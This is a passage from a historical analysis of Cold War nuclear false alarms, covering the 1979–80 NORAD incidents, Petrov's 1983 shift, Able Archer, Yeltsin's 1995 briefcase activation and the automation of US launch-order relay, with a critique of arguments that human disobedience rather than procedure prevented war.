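Brown's figure of under six minutes seems to conflict with another account of November 9. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, that an "Attack Was Underway." Taken literally, this would mean that NORAD decided the attack was real two minutes after the conference had ruled it out.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's anniversary entry, *November 9, 1979*, gives the same eight minutes the opposite meaning. According to the entry, test data flowed into the live system for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD "assessed confidence that no strategic attack was underway."

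This version is much more likely to be right. NORAD expressed its judgment as a level of confidence in the warning, and the lowest level was "no," so dropping that word in copying or summarizing would turn a rejection into a confirmation. According to Brown, NORAD had also been finding inconsistencies since the first minute or so. If NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, the next step would have been a missile attack conference, but Hart and Goldwater found that none had taken place.

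The remaining two-minute difference probably comes from measuring different things. Brown timed the conference's evaluation of the threat, while the eight-minute figure ends at NORAD's own assessment. In June 1980, NORAD judged a warning false 14 minutes before it issued its formal "no," so a two-minute gap would not be unusual. The conference's earlier time matters more for the safety margin because the officers on the conference would have brought in the president.

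### The faulty chip

On May 28, 1980, before the larger alarms of June, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command center's display briefly showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone acted on them, and NORAD started a technical investigation.

The fault returned on June 3 and lasted half an hour. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) compiled a timeline from the Senate report, a memo from Brown to Carter and a NORAD chronology. The times are in Eastern Daylight Time, and some are uncertain by about a minute.

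| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch. |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 2:28–2:29 | NORAD reports all clear and SAC's display clears. The crews shut down their engines but stay on board. |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs. |
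| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference. Soon afterwards, a display shows 220 ICBMs that have already landed. |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post launches. |
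| 2:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no." |
| 2:57 | The conference ends. SAC ends its own alert a minute later. |

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different attacks or none. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the memo Podvig used, Brown added that the direct sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the start.

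The cause was a failed 46-cent integrated circuit in a device that converted NORAD's finished analysis into messages for the other posts. NORAD constantly sent a filler message over the lines to confirm that they were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. The failed chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s, so a row of zeros could become 2, 200 or 2,020. Which posts received the altered numbers was also random.

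Podvig points out that random 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles of May 28, or the six that appeared on one display on June 6. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The engineers who examined the chip for NORAD still blamed it, after ruling out tarnish on its pins. The chip is therefore well established as the faulty device, though its exact behavior is somewhat less certain.

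NORAD's own screens showed nothing wrong throughout, because they received its data by another route. When SAC telephoned about a warning of 200 missiles, NORAD staff could report that they had detected no launches, but they could not see the message that had caused the alarm because they had no means of viewing what NORAD transmitted to others.

If a person at NORAD had relayed the warning by voice, the random 2s would not have left NORAD, because no one there had a false number to read out. The November error would have passed through such a relay for at least the first minute, because the simulated attack was on NORAD's own display. A human relay protects against errors that arise downstream of the last person to see the original data, but much less against errors already present in what that person sees.

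### The aircraft that took off anyway

By 2:28 on June 3, NORAD had told SAC there was no attack. The conference ended 29 minutes later, and the alert spread in the meantime. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the Pentagon officer had called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this far too generous and asks why ending the incident required a higher-level call if everyone already thought the data were false.

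That call set off standard measures to protect the command system, including the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post. Hart and Goldwater say it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the NORAD staff officer's chronology that Podvig used, puts the launch at 2:51, 11 minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false but three minutes before its formal "no." The aircraft needed about seven minutes to get into the air, so the two accounts agree if the crew received its order at 2:51. The aircraft stayed up for several hours. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, near Washington, taxied into position and held there.

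The officers had already found the error, so these extra minutes added no safety margin and only let a procedure continue. Acting on NORAD's first answer would have been safer.

On June 6, the false missile warnings recurred. NORAD had returned its computers to their June 3 configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and software meant to catch it did not work. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the alternate center's showed 2,020 missiles, and the Pentagon's showed six. SAC's crews started their engines again two minutes later.

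NORAD now took three and a half minutes to give its formal "no", compared with 29 on June 3. In the meantime, SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon center had set up a permanently open telephone conference. This probably sped up the answer, though officers had also seen the same fault very recently. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, confirms that the alarm stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference and that the National Emergency Airborne Command Post did not move. SAC nevertheless stayed on alert for 17 minutes after the first false display, which Podvig finds hard to justify when everyone knew the system was producing errors.

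### Evidence compared with delay

The next table compares the 12 alarms. "Evidence" means information from another source exposed the error, and "delay" means the passing of time did. The entries in the last column are judgments, since no investigator sorted the cases this way.

| Alarm | False signal | Who received it | What exposed it | Time taken | What did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
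| October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | NORAD | Khrushchev was in New York | Short; no exact figure | Evidence |
| November 1961 | Lines to Thule and NORAD went dead | SAC | Report from a B-52 near Thule | No exact figure | Evidence |
| October 1962 | Test data and a satellite taken for a missile | NORAD | No explosion at the predicted time | Until predicted impact | Delay |
| May 1967 | Solar noise resembling jamming | Radar sites and commanders | Solar forecasters | No exact figure | Evidence |
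| October 3, 1979 | Falling rocket body taken for a missile | NORAD, Pentagon, a White House aide | No second radar track; impact time passing | A few minutes | Both |
| November 9, 1979 | Simulated mass attack | Several command posts | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Doubts in 1 minute; rejected in under 6 | Evidence |
| March 5, 1980 | Simulated target | NORAD | The radar site was not yet in service | About 1 minute | Evidence |
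| March 6, 1980 | Satellite test data | NORAD, SAC, Pentagon | Notice of the test; open voice line | Under 4 minutes | Evidence |
| March 15, 1980 | Real launch with a misleading track | NORAD, SAC, Pentagon, a White House aide | Tracking placed the impacts in Kamchatka | 5 minutes | Both |
| May 28, 1980 | 2,020 and 9,000 missiles | SAC, alternate center | The numbers vanished | 6 seconds | Delay, barely |
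| June 3, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | SAC, Pentagon | Sensors showed nothing; displays disagreed | 3 minutes to all clear; 32 to end the conference | Evidence |
| June 6, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | SAC, Pentagon, alternate center | Same as June 3, with an open voice line | 3.5 minutes | Evidence |

Officers relied mainly on evidence to recognize false warnings in eight of the 12 cases. Waiting mattered most in October 1962, when the second source had failed. It also helped when a sensor had picked up a real object, because the object's path became clearer as officers watched. Waiting helped little with a simulated attack or a random number in a message, because a simulation can run for any length of time and the faulty chip kept generating false missile reports for half an hour.

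Even so, a second display was useful only if somebody had time to check it before acting. On June 3, SAC's crews started their engines two minutes after the first false display, a minute before NORAD's all clear. Automatic distribution did reduce the margin in this respect, since SAC received the false number directly and had orders to act on any sign of an attack.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 reached more people and set more aircraft moving than earlier ones, but officers usually recognized them as false within a few minutes. There are too few exact timings from the 1960s to tell whether the computer network corrected its errors faster or slower than the older system. The list also overrepresents alarms that investigators studied, and small computer errors before June 1980 left no records.

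Disagreement between the displays in June 1980 also showed that the warning was false. The simulated attack in November was more convincing because it was coherent and appeared on NORAD's screens as well as everyone else's. Every post was seeing copies of one computer's output, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, though it might have looked like it. Only the direct sensor data counted as a second source.

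### The repairs

After June, engineers and commanders changed both the equipment and the rules. The repairs that Hart and Goldwater describe mostly added checks.

NORAD changed the filler message to report only the condition of the line, with no field for missile numbers, so a corrupted filler could no longer be mistaken for an attack. New software tracked each message as it was prepared and checked whether the output matched the input. NORAD also installed a display showing its staff what they were sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded if the system transmitted a real warning message.

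Under the old rule, SAC's duty officer alerted the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. The new rule required him, under most conditions, to first compare data directly from the sensors with data from NORAD. In Budura's more exact account, SAC would not change its posture until NORAD had expressed sufficient confidence in the warning or SAC had received direct data from the sensors.

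This is the clearest case in these records of a deliberate pause before an alert. The pause was risky because bombers had only a few minutes to escape an attack. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's actions in June on those grounds and called starting the engines prudent. The comparison could be quick, since both sets of data were already on SAC's displays, and it would have prevented both June alerts if the officer had followed it.

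Other repairs put people back into the chain. The open telephone line between command posts became permanent so that false displays could be identified quickly, according to the Department of Defense memo. NORAD also switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, but lost some displays it used to assess an attack in detail. A separate test facility, which NORAD had once been unable to afford, began operating in September 1980.

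Hart and Goldwater's investigation found support for putting all the warning equipment under a single commander, and SAC was an obvious candidate. As a further safeguard, they recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding. They noted that nobody had studied the question formally, but everyone they asked thought the two judgments should be independent.

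They also questioned whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, given the "air of confusion" after the June 3 alarm. Brown similarly feared that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a true one. Requiring SAC to wait for a second source reduces false alerts, but it also gives an attacker a reason to interfere with that source.

### Were these near misses?

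Hart and Goldwater rejected the idea that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. The electronics had produced wrong information, people had evaluated it correctly, and senior civilian and military leaders controlled many more steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. A commentary on Warrior Maven, a military news site, cites their report in calling near-miss claims "greatly exaggerated," partly because no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

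UPI (2019), by contrast, described the November alarm as "one of the closer calls of the Cold War." Part of the disagreement arises because people are judging different alarms. Hart and Goldwater's verdict concerned the June alarms, when the false data were easier to recognize. Brown, who had found the November alarm reassuring overall, told Carter after the June alarms, "I consider the situation to be very serious." He still trusted the safeguards to prevent any irreversible act.

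The decision times that Barrett and colleagues used give a rough measure of the margin in November. A president facing ICBMs would have had about 20 minutes to decide, so a correction at six minutes would have left about 14. For submarine missiles, he would have had a little over three minutes, and the display showed more than 200 of them. If he had been on the line from the start and had acted at that deadline, the conference's ruling would have come too late, but the officers' doubts in the first minute would have come in time. He was not on the line, and another conference would have had to take place before the alarm reached him.

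Scott Sagan objects, in the National Security Archive's summary, that the same errors could have turned out worse at another time. Officers might have been jumpier during a serious dispute with Moscow, or a Soviet missile test might have coincided with the false display. A coinciding test would have weakened the check that worked in November and June, when officers could dismiss the attack because the sensors showed nothing. If the simulation had appeared during the training launches of the following March, the satellites would have shown real missiles, and the officers would have had to argue about how many there were and where they were going.

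The Senate report is persuasive about what happened in June but is a weaker guide to what would happen in a crisis. Bruce Blair argued that when planners built launch under attack into the war plans in the late 1970s, they weakened an older safeguard, which was to wait for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

American safeguards also could not control how the Soviet Union interpreted the alerts. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." In June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might raise their own alert if they saw American forces going on alert. An official declined to rule this out and said he hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

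## Officers and leaders who waited

Three years after the June alarms, a Soviet officer had to judge a false attack warning himself. His is the best-known case of someone with the authority to pass on a warning, or to act on it, holding back. Whether such hesitation creates a safety margin depends on what the person knows and who else could still stop the process.

### Petrov's shift

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the new Soviet early-warning satellites. Soviet ground radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of incoming warheads, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Petrov's center had to validate any satellite warning before forwarding it to the main early-warning command center.

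He knew Oko unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning its programs and worked regular shifts in the bunker to keep track of how the system performed. The Soviet military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH." The computer rated the warning's reliability as high. More reports followed until the system showed five American missiles on their way. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above a missile field in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor, which can happen near the equinox.

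Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles. He also had no confirmation from telescopes or radar, as Korducki (2025) recounts in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The lack of radar confirmation meant little, because missiles just launched from Montana would not have been visible to radar for about another 15 minutes. His doubts therefore rested mainly on the small number of missiles and on his knowledge of the software.

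According to *The New York Times*'s 2017 obituary, Stanislav Petrov decided that the alarm was false about five minutes after it began, and told his superiors so. He was not certain, and knew he had been right only after some 23 minutes, when nothing had landed.

### A correction to an automatic report

BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* gives the popular version, in which Petrov breached his instructions by deciding not to report the launches to his superiors. Korducki writes that he called his commanders and reported a false alarm. The difference matters because his silence could have stopped the warning only if it could not have gone further up the chain without him.

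The alert probably reached the General Staff without Petrov's involvement. David Hoffman, who interviewed him for *The Washington Post* in 1999, reported that a single launch would not normally have gone straight up the chain, but that several in quick succession had triggered an electronic alert, which reached the General Staff before Petrov could judge whether the launches were real. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) repeats this account. Forden and colleagues had called automatic forwarding only "possible," inferring it from Petrov's recollection that the General Staff seemed to be calling him for information. Pavel Podvig, one of Forden's coauthors, was more definite by 2025, when he told Korducki that any launch alert moved up the chain automatically.

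Petrov's call most likely corrected a computer report that his superiors already had, and that would have stood if he had said nothing. Podvig's knowledge of the system and the calls from Petrov's superiors both support this. But no published Soviet log settles it, and much of the evidence comes from Petrov's own memory.

### Did he prevent a war?

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* suggests that Petrov's decision may have prevented all-out nuclear war. Podvig disagrees. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. The air defense forces, the General Staff and the national leadership all stood above Petrov, and false alarms were common enough that there were procedures for verifying them. Even if all these people had believed the warning, he says, the leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only enabled the system to transmit a launch order. They would have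 decided to fire only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

Petrov saw his position differently. He told the BBC that nobody could have corrected his mistake. He may have been wrong about the people above him, but he had to decide without knowing what they would do. Podvig's confidence also goes beyond what he, Forden and Theodore Postol wrote in 2000. They called the incident "all but disastrous" and said it was unclear who then had authority to launch.

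The timing shows roughly how much margin Petrov's call provided. On Podvig's account of Soviet practice, the point of commitment could not come before the first explosions, about 30 minutes after launch, so a correction at minute five left at least 25 minutes. If Soviet leaders had been prepared to launch on warning, the most likely deadline in Barrett and colleagues' model would have been minute 16, and Petrov's call would have left 11 minutes. The ground radars could have exposed the error at about minute 15, one minute before that deadline.

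He therefore corrected the error early, which would have mattered a great deal if his leaders had been readier to launch than Podvig believes. But he alone prevented a war only if every officer above him would have accepted the warning, the radar data would have come too late or been ignored, and the leadership would have launched before any missile landed. Nobody has shown that all of this would have happened.

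Petrov's reasoning would not have worked for every false alarm. He believed that nobody starts a war with five missiles, but in November 1979 NORAD's display showed an attack as large as he had learned to expect. An officer using his rule would have found that alarm more convincing.

Petrov's superiors investigated him, which gave the next officer little reason to hesitate. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat because they would not admit that the military had rushed flawed hardware into service.

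### Brzezinski's night call

The most famous American story of waiting is much harder to verify. It appears in the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, who worked for the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and later became defense secretary. The National Security Archive reproduces the passage. In Gates's account, William Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski believed that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to get confirmation of the launch and the targets, and waited before calling Carter.

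Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no other sensors had picked up a launch. In this account, Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. He waited because he wanted details, not because he doubted the warning, and the wait gave other people time to find the error. If Brzezinski had called, Carter could still have refused to launch.

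Sources disagree on when this happened. The National Security Archive's 2012 commentary and IPS both give November 9, 1979. Boing Boing (2016) quotes a *New Yorker* article by Eric Schlosser that gives June 3, 1980, and puts the first report at 220 missiles. Press reports at the time placed the November alarm at 10:50 a.m. in Washington, which rules out a call at 3 a.m. Gates, however, blames an exercise tape, which matches the November alarm.

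Odom's notes make June 3 doubtful, although the hour fits and the displays that night did show 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles. The National Security Archive quotes him as writing to Brzezinski about June 3, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." Brzezinski would hardly have needed to be told this if Odom had woken him three times that night.

The timing of Odom's calls is also hard to explain. In October 1979, he had written that the White House switchboard alerted him at the lowest warning level, which happened two or three times a year. That level must have been a threat assessment conference, since missile display conferences took place several times a day. The June conference began only five minutes before NORAD's formal "no," so all three calls, including one reporting an all-out attack, would have had to fit into roughly those five minutes, when the officers on the line already thought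 the data were wrong.

A few days later, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to have outsiders investigate the warning system. He also wanted a command system that could survive an attack and let the president choose when to respond, instead of having to do so in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD." The released text contains no mention of a night call, though some lines remain classified.

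Brzezinski may well have received an alarming call, but the version in Gates's memoir looks like a mixture of several alarms, and Gates was repeating someone else's recollection more than 15 years later. That account is poor evidence that a particular delay of minutes kept a false warning from the president. The Pentagon duty officer who held back a higher-level call on October 3, 1979, is a better American example, because Odom described what he did on the same day.

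### Perroots and the alert he did not recommend

Leonard Perroots had more time than any of these men. He was the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise from November 7 to 11, 1983, that simulated the release of nuclear weapons. During the exercise, he learned that Soviet air units in Eastern Europe had gone to an unusual level of alert. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots advised him to keep watching, because he did not think the evidence justified a change.

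No known rule obliged him to recommend an alert, and Minter could have overruled him. A higher American alert would still have been many steps from a launch. The danger was that Soviet officers might have taken it as confirmation that the exercise was cover for an attack.

The degree of danger depends on what Soviet leaders believed. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which oversees US intelligence for the White House, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and reported in 1990 that the Soviet fear may well have been real. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, the board found that Warsaw Pact military activity during the exercise was unprecedented. In February 1983, the KGB had told its officers abroad to expect seven to ten days between a NATO decision to strike and the attack, so a crisis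 of this kind would have unfolded over days.

The historian Simon Miles rejects this picture in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing from Eastern bloc archives that Soviet officials and their allies recognized Able Archer as an exercise and did not expect an imminent attack. The board's evidence shows unusual military activity more clearly than it shows what Soviet leaders thought, and much of its discussion of the exercise remains secret. *The National Interest* also criticizes the board for saying little about American naval and air operations near Soviet borders, which may have prompted some of the activity.

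Perroots came to think that the danger had been serious. He later saw reports that Soviet air units had prepared more extensively than he had realized, and wrote in 1989 that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known. The board judged that the officers had acted correctly, but on instinct. If so, faster reporting of the Soviet preparations might have led to the wrong decision, so a lack of information, like delay, can be an accidental source of restraint.

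### Yeltsin and the briefcase

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but Norway's notice of the launch had not reached the radar crews. Its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Officers activated the Cheget briefcase, and President Boris Yeltsin conferred with his military chiefs while they tracked the rocket.

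Hoffman reported in *The Washington Post* in 1998 that senior officers worked out after about eight minutes that the rocket was heading far out to sea. The deadline for a response was then only a few minutes away. Yeltsin gave no launch order. No rule required one, and nobody above him could have corrected a mistake. He announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

In Hoffman's account, waiting largely resolved the alarm, as it had with the falling rocket body in October 1979. Each extra minute of tracking made the rocket's destination clearer. But it is unclear how close Yeltsin came to launching. Geoffrey Forden argued in a 2001 study for the Cato Institute that Russia's satellites were working and could show that no mass attack had begun from the American missile fields. A single rocket would then have been weak grounds for retaliation. Skeptics have also suggested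 that Yeltsin talked up the episode to look resolute during the war in Chechnya.

The doubt affects Barrett and colleagues' model, which based its one-in-three chance of a launch in a calm period on this single case. If Yeltsin never faced a real choice, the estimate should go back to one in two, the average before they counted him. It would rise even though the incident was less dangerous, because the behavior of a leader who was never tempted to launch tells us little about what a tempted leader would do.

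### Orlando's case for disobedience

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, drew a general argument from such cases in the journal *Survival* in 2026. According to a summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he argues that people have repeatedly prevented disaster by using common sense instead of following their instructions. In his view, deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, and doubt, fear and caution help keep it stable. He argues that a machine carrying out its instructions would lack them. He would let artificial intelligence analyze data but not decide on a launch.

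Two of Orlando's examples are weaker than his argument requires. One is the radar alarm of October 1960, when echoes from the moon looked like an attack. By his own account, the radar station explained the signal before NORAD informed the president, so staff corrected the error by checking, not by disobeying. The other example is Petrov. Orlando writes that Petrov did nothing when procedure required him to tell his superiors, and that they would almost certainly have ordered a launch. But they probably already had the warning, and a launch was very unlikely given Podvig's account of Soviet procedure.

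The other cases in this section do not help him much either:

| Person | What the rules required | What he did | Departure from instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon duty officer, October 1979 | A higher-level call, according to Odom | Held the call back | Yes, if Odom was right |
| Brzezinski, date uncertain | No known deadline for calling the president | Reportedly waited for confirmation | No |
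| Petrov, September 1983 | Validate the warning and report | Reported it as false | Disputed |
| Perroots, November 1983 | No known duty to recommend an alert | Advised against one | No |
| Yeltsin, January 1995 | No duty to launch | Gave no order | No |

The June 1980 false alarms support Orlando's argument better, because in that case the officers followed their instructions. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig points out that the officers could see from satellite and radar data that no attack was under way, yet they gave great weight to a display of random numbers and worked through their checklists. Hart and Goldwater had asked whether any checklist could cover every situation. Podvig suggests that it might have helped if the checklists had included an option for an officer who did not trust the system and could not explain its behavior.

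His suggestion also shows a way around Orlando's conclusion. If an officer is right to stop and check, the rules can require it, as the Strategic Air Command's two-source rule did after June 1980. An officer who hesitates under such a rule is obeying it, and his successors can do the same without sharing his temperament.

Orlando also concedes that automatic retaliation could strengthen deterrence, because an attacker who expects a response without conscience or hesitation has more reason not to attack. The same point counts against relying on human doubt, since an enemy who expected American or Russian officers to disbelieve a warning might be more tempted to launch a surprise attack.

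### The cases that are missing

All the warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union have so far been false, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking at the evidence would have been right every time. Good judgment means disbelieving false warnings and believing true ones, but only the first ability has been tested.

Hesitation is judged differently when the attack turns out to be real. On the morning of December 7, 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, and they attacked Pearl Harbor less than an hour later. Tyler had a sensible reason to doubt the warning, as Petrov did. Collections of nuclear close calls include no case like Tyler's because no nuclear attack has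 followed a warning.

The record leaves out failures of the opposite kind too. If an officer or leader had believed a false warning and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. The sample is also tiny. Suppose all five men in the table faced a real choice and had the same chance of making a disastrous mistake. Even if that chance were as high as 45%, the probability that all five would avoid one would still be about 5% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

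People also retell stories about a lone officer more often than stories about a routine that worked. Almost none of the 147 missile display conferences held on possible threats in 1979 and the first half of 1980 is well known. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and only the one in October 1979 may have involved a broken rule. In the other three, officers followed procedure, which ended the November and March alarms quickly but prolonged the one in June. None of the four led to an attack, so this small but more complete set does not show that departing from instructions was safer than following them.

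A fair test would include every warning in a given period, even the routine ones, and record what the instructions said before the outcome was known. Researchers would then compare officers who faced similar evidence, some of whom followed their instructions and some of whom did not. They would also need to measure how long each correction took and which forces moved in the meantime, because none of the alarms led to war. NORAD's conference logs could supply some of this data for the United States, but no comparable Soviet records are public.

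Logs cannot show how the same officers would treat a real attack. Exercises could test this if commanders mixed recordings of old false alarms with realistic simulated attacks and gave officers limited time to judge each one. The results would show how often officers believed a false alarm and how often they dismissed an attack. The exercises would not reproduce the fear that Petrov described, because the officers would know that their decisions could not start a war. Hiding the exercise from them would mean putting a simulated attack on live displays, as NORAD did by accident in November 1979.

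## How a launch order reaches the crews

All the cases so far come from the relay of warnings, where people could still find out that no attack was under way. Since the 1960s, the Pentagon has replaced much of the voice traffic, printing and hand-sorting used to relay launch orders with machines. This removed a safety margin only if the older methods gave someone enough time to find an error and stop the crews.

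### From the president to the launch keys

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timetable, starting when Russia launches its missiles. At minute 17, the president tells the Pentagon's command center which strike he wants and proves his identity within 30 seconds. The center formats and sends the order between minutes 18 and 20. By minute 22, the ICBM crews have authenticated the order and aimed and unlocked their missiles, which then leave their silos over five minutes. Russian warheads begin to land between minutes 27 and 30.

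Other published timings often come from Blair too. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes his estimate that the command center would execute an order in "a minute or so," and Knight-Boyle took her two-minute figure for the ICBM crews from his timeline. Blair's own figures also vary. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) writes that as many as 400 missiles could be launched within five minutes of the president's order. In the 2019 timetable, the first missile leaves five minutes after the order and the last leaves after ten.

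The president does not have to speak to a senior officer. Harvey lists people who might receive the president's decision, including the defense secretary, the colonel on duty in the Pentagon and an officer aboard an E-6B aircraft. The president identifies himself with a code printed on a card called the "biscuit", which a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates each day. Checking the code takes a few seconds and confirms only the speaker's identity.

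The president's advisers have their last chance to change his mind just before the command center prepares the formal order. The Congressional Research Service expects questions about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to a refusal. When the president is responding to a warning, however, the officers on the call are relying on the same warning.

Staff in the Pentagon center listen to the conference, so they can start preparing the order before the president has finished choosing. The EAM is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the message, and codes that unlock the weapons. According to Blair, the military fitted such locks to bombers in 1970, to silo-based missiles in 1977 and to submarine missiles in 1997.

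The center then sends the message by several routes. A history by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages military networks, describes an emergency system of relay aircraft, satellites, ground radio and missiles that carried transmitters. The duplication is meant to get the order through if an attack has destroyed some of the links. In a false alarm, all the links would be intact, so the order would travel at full speed.

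Sending an urgent order was already quick half a century ago. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Pentagon center to put all active-duty forces on alert. Commanders Digest, a Pentagon publication, reported the time in the title *Global Alert in Less Than Three Minutes* (1974). This was an alert, not a launch order, and the Pentagon was praising its own network. Even so, this step can't have had many minutes of delay left for later machines to remove.

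The crews' work has changed over time. The National Park Service, which preserves a former Minuteman ICBM launch center in South Dakota, describes the older practice. An alarm sounded, and two officers heard a coded message over a speaker. After verifying it, they unlocked a small red safe and took out two launch keys. Other messages arrived on printers in three racks along one wall, and an officer had to get up to collect the copies.

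Crews today see the message on a screen but still open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the order. In peacetime the missiles point at the open ocean, so the crews enter the number of the strike plan to aim them. They unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the time given in the order.

On a submarine, the captain and executive officer open a safe that holds the fire-control key, and launching reportedly takes four people. According to Blair, the crew must also bring the boat to a depth of about 150 feet and spin up the gyroscopes that guide the missiles. Handling the message takes up little of the roughly 15 minutes before the first launch.

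### The machines that took over the work

In 1956, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Strategic Air Command (SAC), saw a need for better command and control. The resulting data network entered service in 1963, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Automated Command Control System*. It was meant to transmit, process and display information rapidly for SAC's scattered forces.

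By the mid-1970s its hardware was aging, and SAC began to develop a digital replacement, the SAC Digital Network (SACDIN). SACDIN was in place by 1988 and cost nearly $1 billion. Its designers especially emphasized delivering an EAM from end to end within 15 seconds. In its 2016 budget request, the U.S. Air Force still described the network as the main "non-survivable" means of distributing EAMs and asked for money to start replacing it.

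A separate system in the Pentagon, the Improved Emergency Message Automatic Transmission System (IEMATS), prepared the messages. It automated the processing of EAMs for the Joint Chiefs' staff and the commanders responsible for the nuclear war plan. Its stated purpose was to carry messages quickly from national leaders directly to those commanders, the most urgent first. The data sheet *Improved Emergency Message Automatic Transmission System (IEMATS)*, which Air Force captain Paul Orth updated, lists the system's known problems as "None."

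The system's successor is the Defense IEMATS Replacement Command and Control Terminal, or DIRECT. Seven command centers had it by September 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Improved Emergency Message Automated Transmission System (IEMATS)*. DIRECT can prepare, send, receive, acknowledge and re-address EAMs on every available channel. Its stated purpose was "faster and more accurate injection of force direction messages."

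DIRECT automates the clerical work but requires two people to release every message. Unlike the warning network of 1979 and 1980, it leaves the decision to send to people.

The last of these programs, Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT), replaced the consoles in the launch centers. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, an enthusiast's history, describes two official statements of need. In 1986, SAC asked for faster crew reactions because of the growing Soviet threat, and for a way to aim at more mobile targets. In 1987, it complained that years of added equipment had produced "task saturation" and "confusion," which could cause errors in a crisis.

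The Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) system put the two officers side by side at one console. A computer collects messages from three channels, sorts them, discards duplicates and alerts the crew. The Air Force completed the main installation in July 1996, at a cost of about $650 million. According to *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, a page on a Minuteman history website, the consoles eliminated voice telephone alerts and "notoriously smudged and unreadable" teletype messages.

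The largest time savings came in changing targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* says the REACT system cut retargeting tasks of 30 or 40 minutes to a few minutes. With the previous equipment, loading a new target into a Minuteman III took 25 minutes, and a squadron could do only one missile at a time. The official estimate for retargeting all 50 of a squadron's missiles was 20.5 hours.

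The time saved would hardly matter in a false alarm. Minuteman III already carried four stored sets of targets, and crews could switch between them in seconds. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning would almost certainly choose a prepared strike. An order that needed new targets would take longer, but it would be more likely to come in a slower crisis, when there would be more time anyway.

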